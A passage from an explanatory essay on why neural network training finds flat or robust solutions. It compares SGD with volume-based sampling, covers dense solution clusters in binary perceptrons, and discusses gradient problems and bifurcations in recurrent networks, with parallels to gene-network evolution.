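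Different optimisers favour different kinds of flatness. Adam gives each weight its own step size, based on its recent gradients. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), Adam with label noise settles where the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries stops changing along the zero-loss region. In the two-weight network that sum is $a + b$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 10.1 at $(10, 0.1)$. The sums differ by a factor of five, while the traces differ by a factor of 50. Both measures are lower at $(1, 1)$, but they may rank points differently in a larger network.

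A measure that doesn't depend on the units would answer the objection. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses $\mathrm{tr}(G^{-1}H)$, where $G$ describes how strongly the network's predictions respond to each weight change. It argues that minibatch training favours minima where this value is low, under certain assumptions about the noise. On the zero-loss curve of the two-weight network, however, $G$ and $H$ are equal, so the measure is the same at every point (leaving out the direction along the curve, where both are zero). It therefore can't describe the pull that label noise exerts along that curve.

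The walking experiment has the same weakness, because Lehman and colleagues applied noise of the same absolute size to the ES and TRPO networks. If one method produced larger weights, the noise would have changed them proportionally less, and its networks could have seemed more robust for that reason alone. Repeating the test with noise scaled to the size of each layer's weights would show how much of the difference remains.

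## Does training land where most of the parameter space is?

The volume hypothesis holds that training finds a function about as often as random weights would produce it. Chiang and colleagues, who named it, proposed that among the weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data fill far more of the space than those that don't, so training reaches them without any bias of its own.

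This is the neural network version of the argument that common phenotypes arrive first. If it is right, how often training produces a behaviour depends on the total volume of parameter space that behaviour fills, so a fragile behaviour with a large volume would be common in trained networks.

### How unequal the volumes are

A single neuron with two on/off inputs is small enough that we can calculate every volume exactly. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. If we draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ uniformly between −1 and 1, the neuron gives the same answer to every input 54% of the time. It computes "at least one input is on" with probability 2/48 and "both inputs are on" with probability 1/48.

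Now add two training examples: the output should be 0 when both inputs are off and 1 when both are on. Four functions fit. "Both inputs are on" has a volume of 1/48, while "at least one is on", "the first is on" and "the second is on" have 2/48 each. If we keep drawing weights until the neuron fits the examples, we therefore get the first function one time in seven and each of the others two times in seven. In general, this procedure returns a function $f$ that fits the training data $S$ with probability

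$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the volume of $f$ and $P(S)$ is the total volume of all functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule with the volumes as prior probabilities, so researchers call the procedure Bayesian sampling.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated such volumes for a network with seven on/off inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. They drew 100 million random sets of weights. If all functions were equally likely, even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely, but some functions appeared again and again.

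The common functions were simple, meaning that the list of each one's 128 outputs compresses well. The functions' probabilities had the same kind of upper limit as those of phenotypes, and at the fitted slope, 20 extra bits of complexity lower that limit about 200-fold. This pattern is called simplicity bias, and *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists deep networks among the systems that have it, along with RNA and protein structures. Training also succeeded on all of 1,000 functions chosen at random, so the network wasn't limited to simple ones.

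Training does not literally sample parameters at random. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the complexity of the target function, whereas random sampling would have needed exponentially more draws. But training could still reach each function with the same probability as random sampling, only much faster.

### Does training sample by volume?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the minibatch training described earlier. They trained a network a million times to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each run stopped when the network first classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then identified the function each run had learned by the network's answers on 100 other images.

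About $10^{30}$ functions were possible, but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of both the trained networks and the random samples. The probability of reaching a given function by training was typically within a factor of ten of the probability of drawing it at random. The match was similar with other optimisers, with networks trained on film reviews, and when training continued for 64 passes through the data after the network had fitted all of it.

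Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so the sampling probabilities came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of random networks with infinitely wide layers. For real networks, the match is therefore between training and an approximation of parameter-space volume.

The match also depended on the volumes being very unequal. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The average error was 5.8% for sampling and 13.4% for training. They explain that wrong labels make the volumes of the fitting functions less unequal, which lets other influences on training affect the result more.

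Those influences were visible with correct labels too. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error of networks trained with Adam from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the step size then lowered it to 2.14%. So the noise and step size effects described in the previous section change which functions training finds, but in these experiments they were small compared with the differences in volume.

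#### Changing the volumes

A third factor could produce a correlation between volume and training outcomes, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed the volumes and checked whether the outcomes changed to match. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units, in which larger random weights weaken simplicity bias. They drew weights with a standard deviation of 1 or 8 and trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs.

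With a standard deviation of 8, the networks made far more errors on the other 64 inputs when the target was simple. They still had a strong simplicity bias, with the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the weaker bias didn't offset this growth. With a standard deviation of 1, the two effects cancelled almost exactly, so random networks were about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

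Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the work, also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random training examples with a probability of about

$$(1-\epsilon)^m$$

Multiplying this probability of fitting the training data by the volume of functions at each level of complexity reproduced the main trends in the trained networks. By the same formula, a function with a 5% error rate is 5 times as likely to fit 30 examples as one with a 10% error rate, and about 11 million times as likely to fit 300. With enough data, accurate functions can therefore make up most of the parameter space that fits the examples, even if they occupy a much smaller share of the whole space.

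### Guess and check

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, sampled real networks instead of using an infinitely wide approximation. They drew random weights for a small image classifier and kept the networks that classified every training image correctly, a method called guess and check. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, the 2,000 networks they kept classified 82.8% of new images correctly on average, compared with 96.3% for networks trained by gradient descent.

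Chiang and colleagues had used the same method and found almost no difference. Peleg and Hein traced this to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues drew every starting weight from between −1 and 1, which made the outputs so large that the loss nearly vanished as soon as all 16 images were classified correctly. Training then nearly stopped, with some images still close to the boundary, and accuracy on new images was 83.6%. Standard starting weights, which are smaller, raised that accuracy to 96.3%. Random sampling gave the same result at any scale, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by a constant doesn't change how they classify images.

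The finding also makes the 2025 experiment on simplicity bias harder to interpret. Larger random weights changed both the volumes and the starting point of training, so some of the extra errors may have come from the starting point.

But guess and check accepts any network without errors, while gradient descent keeps lowering the loss after it has eliminated every error. The physicists Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*. They call a solution typical if it is drawn uniformly from all solutions, and atypical if it is found by minimising some loss other than the number of errors. So part of the gap between 82.8% and 96.3% reflects a lower loss, and a fair reference ensemble would contain only networks with the same loss as the trained ones.

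Peleg and Hein partly addressed this. After one pass through the data, the trained networks had about the same loss as the sampled ones (after correcting for the scale of the weights) but were still more accurate. They also ran gradient descent starting from networks found by guess and check. Accuracy improved in almost every case, to about the level that training reaches from ordinary starting weights. Networks that generalise well must therefore fill only a small part of the fitting volume in this task, which contradicts the volume hypothesis. However, training could still reduce the loss of the sampled networks by following its slope. This is ordinary selection for a better score, so it isn't evidence of second-order selection.

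The effect of network size supports the same conclusion. Wider networks were more accurate when trained but not when sampled, so training must have benefited from the extra width in a way that volume doesn't explain. Adding depth usually either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it under both methods, which suggests that depth changed the volumes themselves.

Guess and check isn't practical for training sets much larger than these. Random guesses between two digits have a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 images right and about a 1 in 4 billion chance of getting all 32 right, the size of Peleg and Hein's largest training set. With ten digits, the chance of getting 30 images right is 1 in $10^{30}$.

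### When typical networks win

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, got the opposite result. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as energy, and used methods related to Wang–Landau sampling to estimate the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance. They then compared the test performance of trained networks with the most common test performance at the same training loss. This is a fairer comparison than the one using guess and check.

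| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical networks compared with trained ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Clearly better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Clearly better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | About 76% against 68% correct |
| Electrical properties of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

To check the digit result, they ran an ordinary simulation of the "atoms" at a low, constant temperature. Accuracy rose slowly towards 76%, even when they counted only moments with a training loss between 0.040 and 0.041. The network was drifting among weights of nearly equal loss towards the larger volume, much as a population drifts over a neutral network.

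The advantage of typical networks shrank as the networks became wider. On another spiral task it disappeared at a width of 1,000, with just over a million weights. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width helps training more than it helps sampling.

All these volumes depend on the range allowed for each weight, because weights without limits have infinite volume. Yang and colleagues confined each weight to a range that narrows as the network gets wider, and report that other reasonable ranges gave qualitatively the same result.

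### The gap at 30, 300 and 600 images

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of training data explains the conflict. To test this, they used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The number of possible networks is finite, so volume can be defined as a count of networks, without choosing a range for the weights. The base model has 75,958 parameters, a deeper version has slightly more, and a wider one has about twice as many.

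They used Wang–Landau sampling to count how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. Each step changed three to nine weights, and the largest cases took up to nearly four weeks. They defined the typical test accuracy as the most common value among networks that classified every training image correctly. Nearly all the parameter-space volume of these networks lies close to that value, so a network sampled from it at random would almost always have about that test accuracy.

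For the base model on MNIST, typical accuracy was 28.5% with 30 training images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Gradient descent on the full training set reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. Its lead therefore fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. Here are the leads for all the models, including those on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes:

| Model | Lead with full batches (30 / 300 / 600 images) | Lead with minibatches (30 / 300 / 600 images) |
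|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

Gradient training stayed ahead in all 36 comparisons, but all twelve of its leads shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, four grew again: both leads for the deeper model on MNIST, and the minibatch leads for the base and deeper models on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy varied by several points between training runs in these four cases, so the increases may be due to chance.

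We should also expect the lead in percentage points to shrink somewhat as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, typical base networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this measure, training moved further from typical. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, in line with the claim.

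The counts themselves are a similar reason for doubt, because the volume was more sharply concentrated around the typical accuracy when there were more training images. If the logarithm of the volume falls with the square of the distance from the peak, cutting that distance from 30.2 to 13.5 points makes the drop in log-volume five times smaller. But if the peak is also more than five times as sharply curved, the drop becomes larger overall. Trained networks could therefore be closer to the typical accuracy and yet lie in a rarer part of the space.

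The amount of data alone does not reconcile the earlier studies either. Yang and colleagues found that typical networks outperformed those trained by gradient descent with only 40 training points, and their digit task had 250 images, whereas gradient descent was still well ahead with 300 examples in the binary networks. But their digit network had only 362 weights, compared with about 76,000 in the binary base model. The number of examples per weight may matter more than the number of examples, which would also explain why the advantage of typical networks faded with width. Nobody seems to have varied the number of examples and the number of weights separately in the same kind of network.

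The training method, BinaryConnect, stores continuous weights but uses only their signs to compute the outputs. Gradient descent therefore moves through a different space from the one that Pakman and colleagues counted, and the flatness effects described in the previous section may work differently there. But a binary network has a finite list of single-weight changes, just as a genotype has a finite list of mutations. Pakman and colleagues counted networks only by accuracy, but one could also flip each weight in turn to measure the robustness of typical and trained networks, in the same way that biologists test mutations.

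### The volume around one network

The studies so far add up volume over the whole space, however scattered it is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead measure the region around a single trained network. A post by the research group EleutherAI describes the method:

1. Start at the trained weights and pick a random direction.
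2. Move in that direction until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by more than a set amount.
3. Calculate how likely random starting weights would be to fall along that stretch.
4. Repeat for many directions and take the average.

The result is the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in this region, as long as straight lines from the trained weights can reach all of it. Belrose pointed out a connection with description length, in that each halving of the region adds one bit to the description needed to specify where it is.

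The average is hard to estimate because volume grows quickly with distance. In a network with $n$ weights, a direction in which the region extends to distance $r$ contributes roughly in proportion to $r^n$. With 10,000 weights, a direction that reaches 1% further contributes about $10^{43}$ times as much. A few rare directions can therefore account for almost all the volume, and a random sample may miss them.

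Local volume is closer to parameter robustness than total volume is, because it depends on how far the weights can move before the function changes. The two still differ, because a region can have a large volume but be narrow in many directions, as in the fruit fly model.

Local volume has not predicted much about training so far. EleutherAI trained small networks on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock) with different types of unit. Networks with two of these types had similar local volumes, but one type more often led to grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after fitting the training data. If larger weights and extra layers make functions more complex, and complex functions occupy smaller regions of parameter space, local volume should fall as weights grow and layers are added, but in untrained networks it did not.

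More data can only reduce the total volume that fits perfectly, since new examples can rule out weights but can't readmit any. Pakman and colleagues connect the sharper peaks in their counts with work by Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), who studied how the volume of regions with low training loss depends on the amount of data. But a smaller total volume doesn't necessarily make networks more fragile. Suppose 100 separate regions of equal size fit the data, and new examples eliminate 90 of them. The total volume falls tenfold, but the remaining networks are as robust as before. If the examples instead shrink all 100 regions, the total also falls, and the networks become more fragile.

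### What volume predicts for one-way switches

In Kikuchi's gene networks, sampling by volume at a given fitness produces the reference ensemble, in which most high-fitness networks are one-way switches. If training sampled by volume, it would produce mostly one-way switches on a comparable task, including the fragile kind that evolution removed.

For the single self-exciting unit, we can work out the prediction from the regions described earlier. Suppose we draw the feedback $w$ uniformly between 0 and 3 and the threshold $b$ uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. The toggle region has an area of 0.55 and the one-way region an area of 1.45, so 72% of the switches are one-way. If $w$ can go only up to 2, the one-way region shrinks to 0.45, and 45% of the switches are one-way. The prediction depends heavily on the range of weights, so a test would have to use either the range training starts from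 or the range it keeps the weights within.

None of the experiments above can show whether training follows this prediction, because most of them sort networks by test accuracy. Toggles and one-way switches count as the same result if the test, like Kikuchi's fitness score, doesn't measure whether the output turns off again. If the test does measure this, the one-way switch makes errors, and minimising the loss can rule it out without any bias towards robustness.

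Mingard and colleagues come closer, since they sorted networks by their exact answers and so could distinguish two equally accurate functions. But their networks classified still images and had no memory to switch, and they didn't measure how robust each function was to changes in the weights. A function's probabilities under training and sampling also often differed several-fold, so a bias that made fragile functions three times rarer could have gone unnoticed.

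In their experiment with wrong labels, training departed most from what volume predicts when the competing functions were closer in volume, which suggests that such a bias would be easiest to see in those cases. In the single unit, the volumes of toggles and one-way switches differ by a factor of less than three, so even a weak bias in training could decide which is more common.

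## What does training find when most solutions are fragile?

In the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1, nearly every solution breaks if any one weight flips. Yet the algorithms that succeed on it find robust solutions. Among models that mathematicians have largely solved, this is the closest parallel to Kikuchi's result, in which one-way switches dominated the reference ensemble but were rare among evolved networks.

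### Storing random patterns

The neuron has to memorise a set of patterns. Each pattern is a random list of $N$ inputs, $\xi_1$ to $\xi_N$, with a random required output $y$, and all of these are +1 or −1. The neuron stores the pattern if its weighted sum has the right sign:

$$y\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\xi_i > 0$$

A solution is a setting of the weights that stores every pattern. The storage load $\alpha$ is the number of patterns per weight, and the capacity is the highest load at which large networks still have solutions. Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that the capacity is about 0.833, though proving it took more than three decades. At that capacity, 1,000 weights can store about 833 random patterns.

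Gong and Li proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) that at every load above zero, almost all solutions are isolated. Getting from one of them to any other solution requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of all the weights. Huang and Kabashima had already reached this conclusion with methods from physics in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014).

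A rough calculation shows why flipping a single weight is enough to break a solution. With 10,001 weights and 5,000 patterns, the left-hand side of the condition above is a positive odd number for every pattern in a solution. If these numbers follow half of a bell curve, about 80 of them are exactly 1. Flipping a weight moves each number up or down by 2 with about equal probability, so each of these 80 patterns has a one-half chance of failing. The probability that none of them fails is $2^{-80}$, or about one in $10^{24}$. With only 10,001 weights, there is almost certainly no harmless flip, and the solution's mutational robustness is zero.

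Flipping several weights together is also unlikely to reach another solution. Gong and Li proved that a setting $k$ flips away from a solution is itself a solution with probability at most about $e^{-c\sqrt{Nk}}$, where $c$ is a constant. The number of such settings grows with $k$, but too slowly to offset this low probability while $k$ is a small fraction of $N$.

### Dense clusters

*Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares this landscape to a flat golf course with tiny holes far apart. A search that changes a few weights at a time should fail to find a solution there. Yet *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four fast algorithms that work up to loads between 0.69 and 0.75.

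To see what kind of solution these algorithms had found, the researchers started from one and flipped its weights one at a time, keeping only the flips that left every pattern stored. This walk reached solutions that differed from the starting point in a sizeable fraction of the weights. If the starting solution had been isolated, every possible first flip would have lost at least one pattern.

They then looked for such regions mathematically, using what they call local entropy. This is the logarithm of the number of solutions near a given solution $W$, divided by the number of weights:

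$$S(W,d) = \frac{1}{N}\log \mathcal{N}(W,d)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(W,d)$ counts the solutions that differ from $W$ in a fraction $d$ of the weights. (Counting all solutions within that distance gives nearly the same value in a large network, as long as the number of solutions grows with distance.) Baldassi and colleagues weighted each solution by $\mathcal{N}(W,d)^y$ instead of counting all solutions equally, so raising $y$ favours solutions with many neighbours.

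A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a network with 30 binary weights has a million isolated solutions and one dense cluster. In the cluster, ten weights can take either value and the other 20 are fixed, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ solutions. Each cluster solution has $1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176$ solutions within three flips, counting itself, while an isolated solution has only itself.

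| $y$ | Total weight of isolated solutions | Total weight of the cluster | Cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 180,224 | 15% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 31,719,424 | 97% |

In the real perceptron, Baldassi and colleagues found dense regions at every load below capacity. Near the centre of such a region, almost every setting of the weights is a solution. The dense regions appear to belong to one huge connected structure up to a load of about 0.77, where it breaks into pieces. The best of the four algorithms fails at a load just below this.

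These calculations use the replica method, a technique from physics that often gives correct results but doesn't prove them. Gong and Li cite a rigorous result by Abbe, Li and Sly that, at low loads, a connected cluster of solutions stretches across almost the entire space of weights. Any such cluster contains only a tiny share of all solutions.

The volume hypothesis, which holds that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, is wrong in this model. It predicts that training will almost always end on an isolated solution, which does not happen. When another binary perceptron supplied the required outputs, the solutions that the algorithms found also predicted its answers to new inputs better than typical solutions did.

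### Paths of solutions

High local entropy doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can reach a solution, because all of the solution's neighbours might themselves be isolated. Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, therefore introduced the connected ensemble, which counts chains of solutions. Each solution in a chain differs from the next in only a tiny fraction of the weights, but the chain is so long that its two ends have nothing in common. These chains resemble Maynard Smith's picture of proteins that evolve through a series of working neighbours.

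Barbier studied the symmetric binary perceptron, in which each pattern's weighted sum, divided by $\sqrt N$, must lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. A smaller $\kappa$ makes the task harder. The 2025 calculation covered only "no-memory" chains, in which each solution depends directly only on its immediate neighbours, because this kept the mathematics manageable. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Barbier, 2026) dropped this restriction and calculated the load at which connected chains disappear. The capacities in the last column follow from a simple exact formula.

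| $\kappa$ | Load at which connected chains disappear | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.92 |

Between the two loads, solutions exist but Barbier expects local algorithms to fail. An older criterion puts the limit higher. It requires only that the most robust solutions have other solutions at every distance, and such solutions can exist without a path between them.

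The evidence from actual searches covers only the no-memory chains, which become unstable at a load of about 0.74 when $\kappa = 1$. In the 2025 simulations, Barbier started with a $\kappa$ so large that every setting was a solution and lowered it in steps of 0.005. At each step, the program tried random weight flips, guided by a score that penalised sums close to $\pm\kappa$, until it reached an almost unrelated solution. The time this took rose steeply near the predicted limit, where the program rejected nearly every flip. But no-memory chains and the more common kind end in solutions with very similar sums, so a slightly inaccurate score can lead a search to the wrong kind and make it fail at a different load. It is therefore less certain that algorithms can work at loads up to 0.98.

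Connected solutions are also robust. In a typical solution, many sums lie so close to the limits $\pm\kappa$ that small changes push some past them. Connected solutions have few sums near the limits, and fewer still as the load approaches the point where the chains disappear.

*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) defines a dense cluster differently, based on a branching tree of solutions. It proves limits for Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes at most in proportion to changes in the input.

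### Do algorithms favour robust solutions, or can they reach no others?

Recent proofs support the idea that training cannot reliably find isolated solutions. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider algorithms whose output barely changes when the patterns change slightly. Such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If it almost always finds some solution, its probability of finding an isolated one is close to zero.

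The proof concerns the neighbourhood of an isolated solution after a slight change in the patterns. The algorithm's output has to stay in that neighbourhood, which may now contain no solutions, or several, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find exactly one there.

*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) proves a stronger result for algorithms that set the weights one at a time and never revise them. When only a few weights remain, at most one way of setting them can complete an isolated solution, because two ways would give two nearby solutions. The algorithm would have to get every remaining sign right without seeing the inputs that later weights will multiply. Its probability of finding an isolated solution goes to zero as the network grows, even with unlimited computing time. One algorithm of this type provably finds solutions up to a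 load of 0.327, so those solutions must be among the rare non-isolated ones.

Neither proof assumes any bias towards robustness, whereas second-order selection would favour the dense cluster even in a large population that already contained every solution.

Some perceptron algorithms, however, are themselves biased towards dense regions of solutions. Baldassi and colleagues built one that follows local entropy instead of the number of errors. It solved the task up to a load of at least 0.65, in a time nearly proportional to the number of weights. The time needed by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes stricter about errors, grew exponentially. The bias makes solutions reachable for Baldassi and colleagues' algorithm, so the two explanations overlap in this case.

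Starting each algorithm on an isolated solution would distinguish them. An algorithm that changes weights only after an error would stay there, because the solution makes no errors, while one that follows local entropy should move away.

The choice of loss matters too. Isolated solutions are the majority only if every solution counts equally. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, calculated that typical solutions are no longer isolated if solutions with sums close to zero are penalised strongly enough. Many standard losses, such as cross-entropy, keep falling as the sums move away from zero. An algorithm that minimises such a loss can find robust solutions only because they have a lower loss, which is ordinary selection.

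Malatesta and colleagues also studied networks that make some errors. In the version where another perceptron supplies the outputs, that perceptron's own weights are the only perfect solution at loads between about 1.25 and 1.49, and known algorithms can't find them. But an algorithm that tolerates errors reached a broad region of settings that make a few training errors and still predict new outputs well. The lower, broader peak wins here because the search can't find the higher one, so the outcome only resembles survival of the flattest.

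### How far the parallel with gene networks goes

Every solution of the perceptron does the same job. Isolated and clustered solutions therefore correspond to fragile and robust versions of one behaviour, like Kikuchi's two ways of building a one-way switch, and not to different behaviours like one-way switches and toggles. A search that can't reach isolated solutions would exclude a behaviour only if all the networks that produce it were isolated. It could still find a behaviour that also had a robust version, as the one-way switch did.

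The algorithms also differ from ordinary training. Plain gradient descent can't work directly on weights that must be either +1 or −1. Most of the successful methods pass estimates between weights and patterns, or use simple rules for switching individual weights. In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) did test BinaryNet, a gradient-based method similar to BinaryConnect, but none of the methods they tested got past the load at which the dense region breaks up.

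Some evidence comes from larger networks with binary weights. In 2015, Baldassi and colleagues trained one with about ten million weights on the MNIST digits. It classified every training image correctly and misclassified 1.25% of new ones. A random walk through neighbouring solutions again showed that the trained network's solution belonged to a large connected cluster. That solution classified new images better than the solutions the walk reached later, so the algorithm had not picked an average member of the cluster.

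### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, a solution that satisfies every condition with some room to spare always survives a small enough change, so fragility becomes a matter of degree. The 2023 study examined a perceptron with continuous weights of fixed total length. Each pattern's sum, divided by $\sqrt N$, had to be at least $\kappa$, with $\kappa$ below zero, so slightly wrong answers still counted as correct. (If $\kappa$ is zero or higher, the solutions always form a single connected region.)

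Even typical solutions had a substantial volume of other solutions around them at every distance. Rarer solutions lay in wider, flatter regions, and the algorithms tended to find these when they existed. At $\kappa = -0.5$, the widest region broke up at a load of about 4.2, but minibatch gradient descent on continuous weights still found solutions above that load and seemed to keep finding them almost up to capacity. No known algorithm finds solutions beyond the corresponding point when the weights are binary.

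So the barrier that keeps algorithms away from fragile solutions in the binary perceptron seems to be missing in this continuous one. The loss alone could explain why gradient descent found flat, robust solutions, without any further bias from the search. When the researchers trained with cross-entropy, the measured local entropy closely matched the value they had calculated for a minimum of that loss.

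Kikuchi's gene networks are closer to the binary case, because their connections are either present or absent, while most trained neural networks have continuous weights. Baldassi and colleagues expect this difference to matter less in deep networks, but note that the question still needs theoretical work.

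## Which kinds of memory do trained recurrent networks learn?

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can have one attractor or several, as a gene network can. On standard memory tasks, training usually produces simple memories: a few separate attractors, a line or ring of resting states, or a repeating cycle. Small weights and ease of learning explain these results better than parameter robustness does, although most of the experiments did not measure it directly.

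### Why stable memories are hard to learn

To learn that an early input matters, gradient descent needs to know how a small change in the network's state at that time would affect the output much later. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that this conflicts with holding information reliably for a long time. If $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $L_T$ is the loss at a later time $T$, the gradient is a sum over all the earlier steps:

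$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial W} = \sum_{t \le T} \frac{\partial L_T}{\partial x_T}\,\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial W}$$

The last factor covers only the direct effect of the weights at step $t$. The middle factor spans the delay, and *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* traces the difficulty to it, because it is a product with one term for every step:

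$$\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_t} = \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \frac{\partial x_k}{\partial x_{k-1}}$$

A memory withstands disturbances if small differences in state shrink from step to step. But then each step multiplies those differences by a factor smaller than 1, and the product of these factors falls exponentially with the delay.

The self-exciting unit from earlier, $x_{\text{new}} = \tanh(wx + I - b)$, shows how severe this is. Each term in the product is $w(1 - x_{\text{new}}^2)$. Here are the values when the unit sits in its high state with zero input and $b = 0$:

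| Feedback $w$ | High state | Share of a small change left after 1 step | Share left after 10 steps | Shift in $b$ that the one-way switch survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.71 | 62% | 1 in 120 | 0.078 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 39% | 1 in 11,000 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 17% | 1 in 60 million | 0.467 |

The settings that best resist shifts in the threshold also let the least gradient through. Recent steps still contribute some gradient, which can adjust the unit's level but carries almost no information about the input that moved the unit to that level.

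### A jump in the loss

Gradients can also become too large. Suppose the unit has $w = 1.5$ and starts in its low state with zero input. The input then rises to 0.5 and stays there, and the unit should settle at an output of 1. We train only the threshold $b$, with the loss $\frac12(x-1)^2$. The unit turns on at an input of $b + 0.208$, so an input of 0.5 turns it on only if $b$ is below 0.292.

| Threshold $b$ | Settled output | Loss | Slope of the loss |
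|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.86 | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | 1.36 | 7.3 |
| 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The slope grows without limit as $b$ approaches the switching point from above. Then the loss drops almost to zero in one jump, and the slope becomes nearly zero.

The result then depends on the step size. From $b = 0.3$, one step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the threshold to −0.43, where the unit is on at every allowed input. One step with $\eta = 0.01$ lowers it to 0.227, where the unit is a toggle switch. Lowering the threshold further still raises the output slightly, so $b$ keeps falling slowly, and about 180 steps later the unit has become a one-way switch. The loss doesn't depend on whether the unit turns off again, so nothing stops this drift, and robustness plays no part in causing it.

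The jump also makes some targets impossible to reach. With $w = 1.5$, no value of $b$ takes the unit from its low state to a settled output between −0.58 and 0.92, so training could never reach a target of 0.3. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) credits the neuroscientist Kenji Doya with first pointing out both problems in a single unit of this type.

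### Bifurcations in larger networks

The unit's jump comes from the saddle-node bifurcation described earlier. Other kinds of bifurcation also make attractors appear, vanish or lose their stability after a small change in a parameter. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether bifurcations cause the jumps seen during training in larger recurrent networks. One group looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and found none, while another observed large gradients where the network's behaviour changed.

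Eisenmann and colleagues studied networks whose units pass positive signals through unchanged and block negative ones. They proved that the gradient grows without limit in one type of bifurcation, where an attractor moves off to infinity. For example, a single unit with $x_{\text{new}} = ax + 1$ has an attractor at $1/(1-a)$, and the slope of that position with respect to $a$ is $1/(1-a)^2$. As $a$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the attractor moves from 10 to 100 and the slope grows from 100 to 10,000. They also proved that the gradient falls to zero in another type, where an attractor hits the border between a unit's active and silent ranges. Both results hold for networks of any size.

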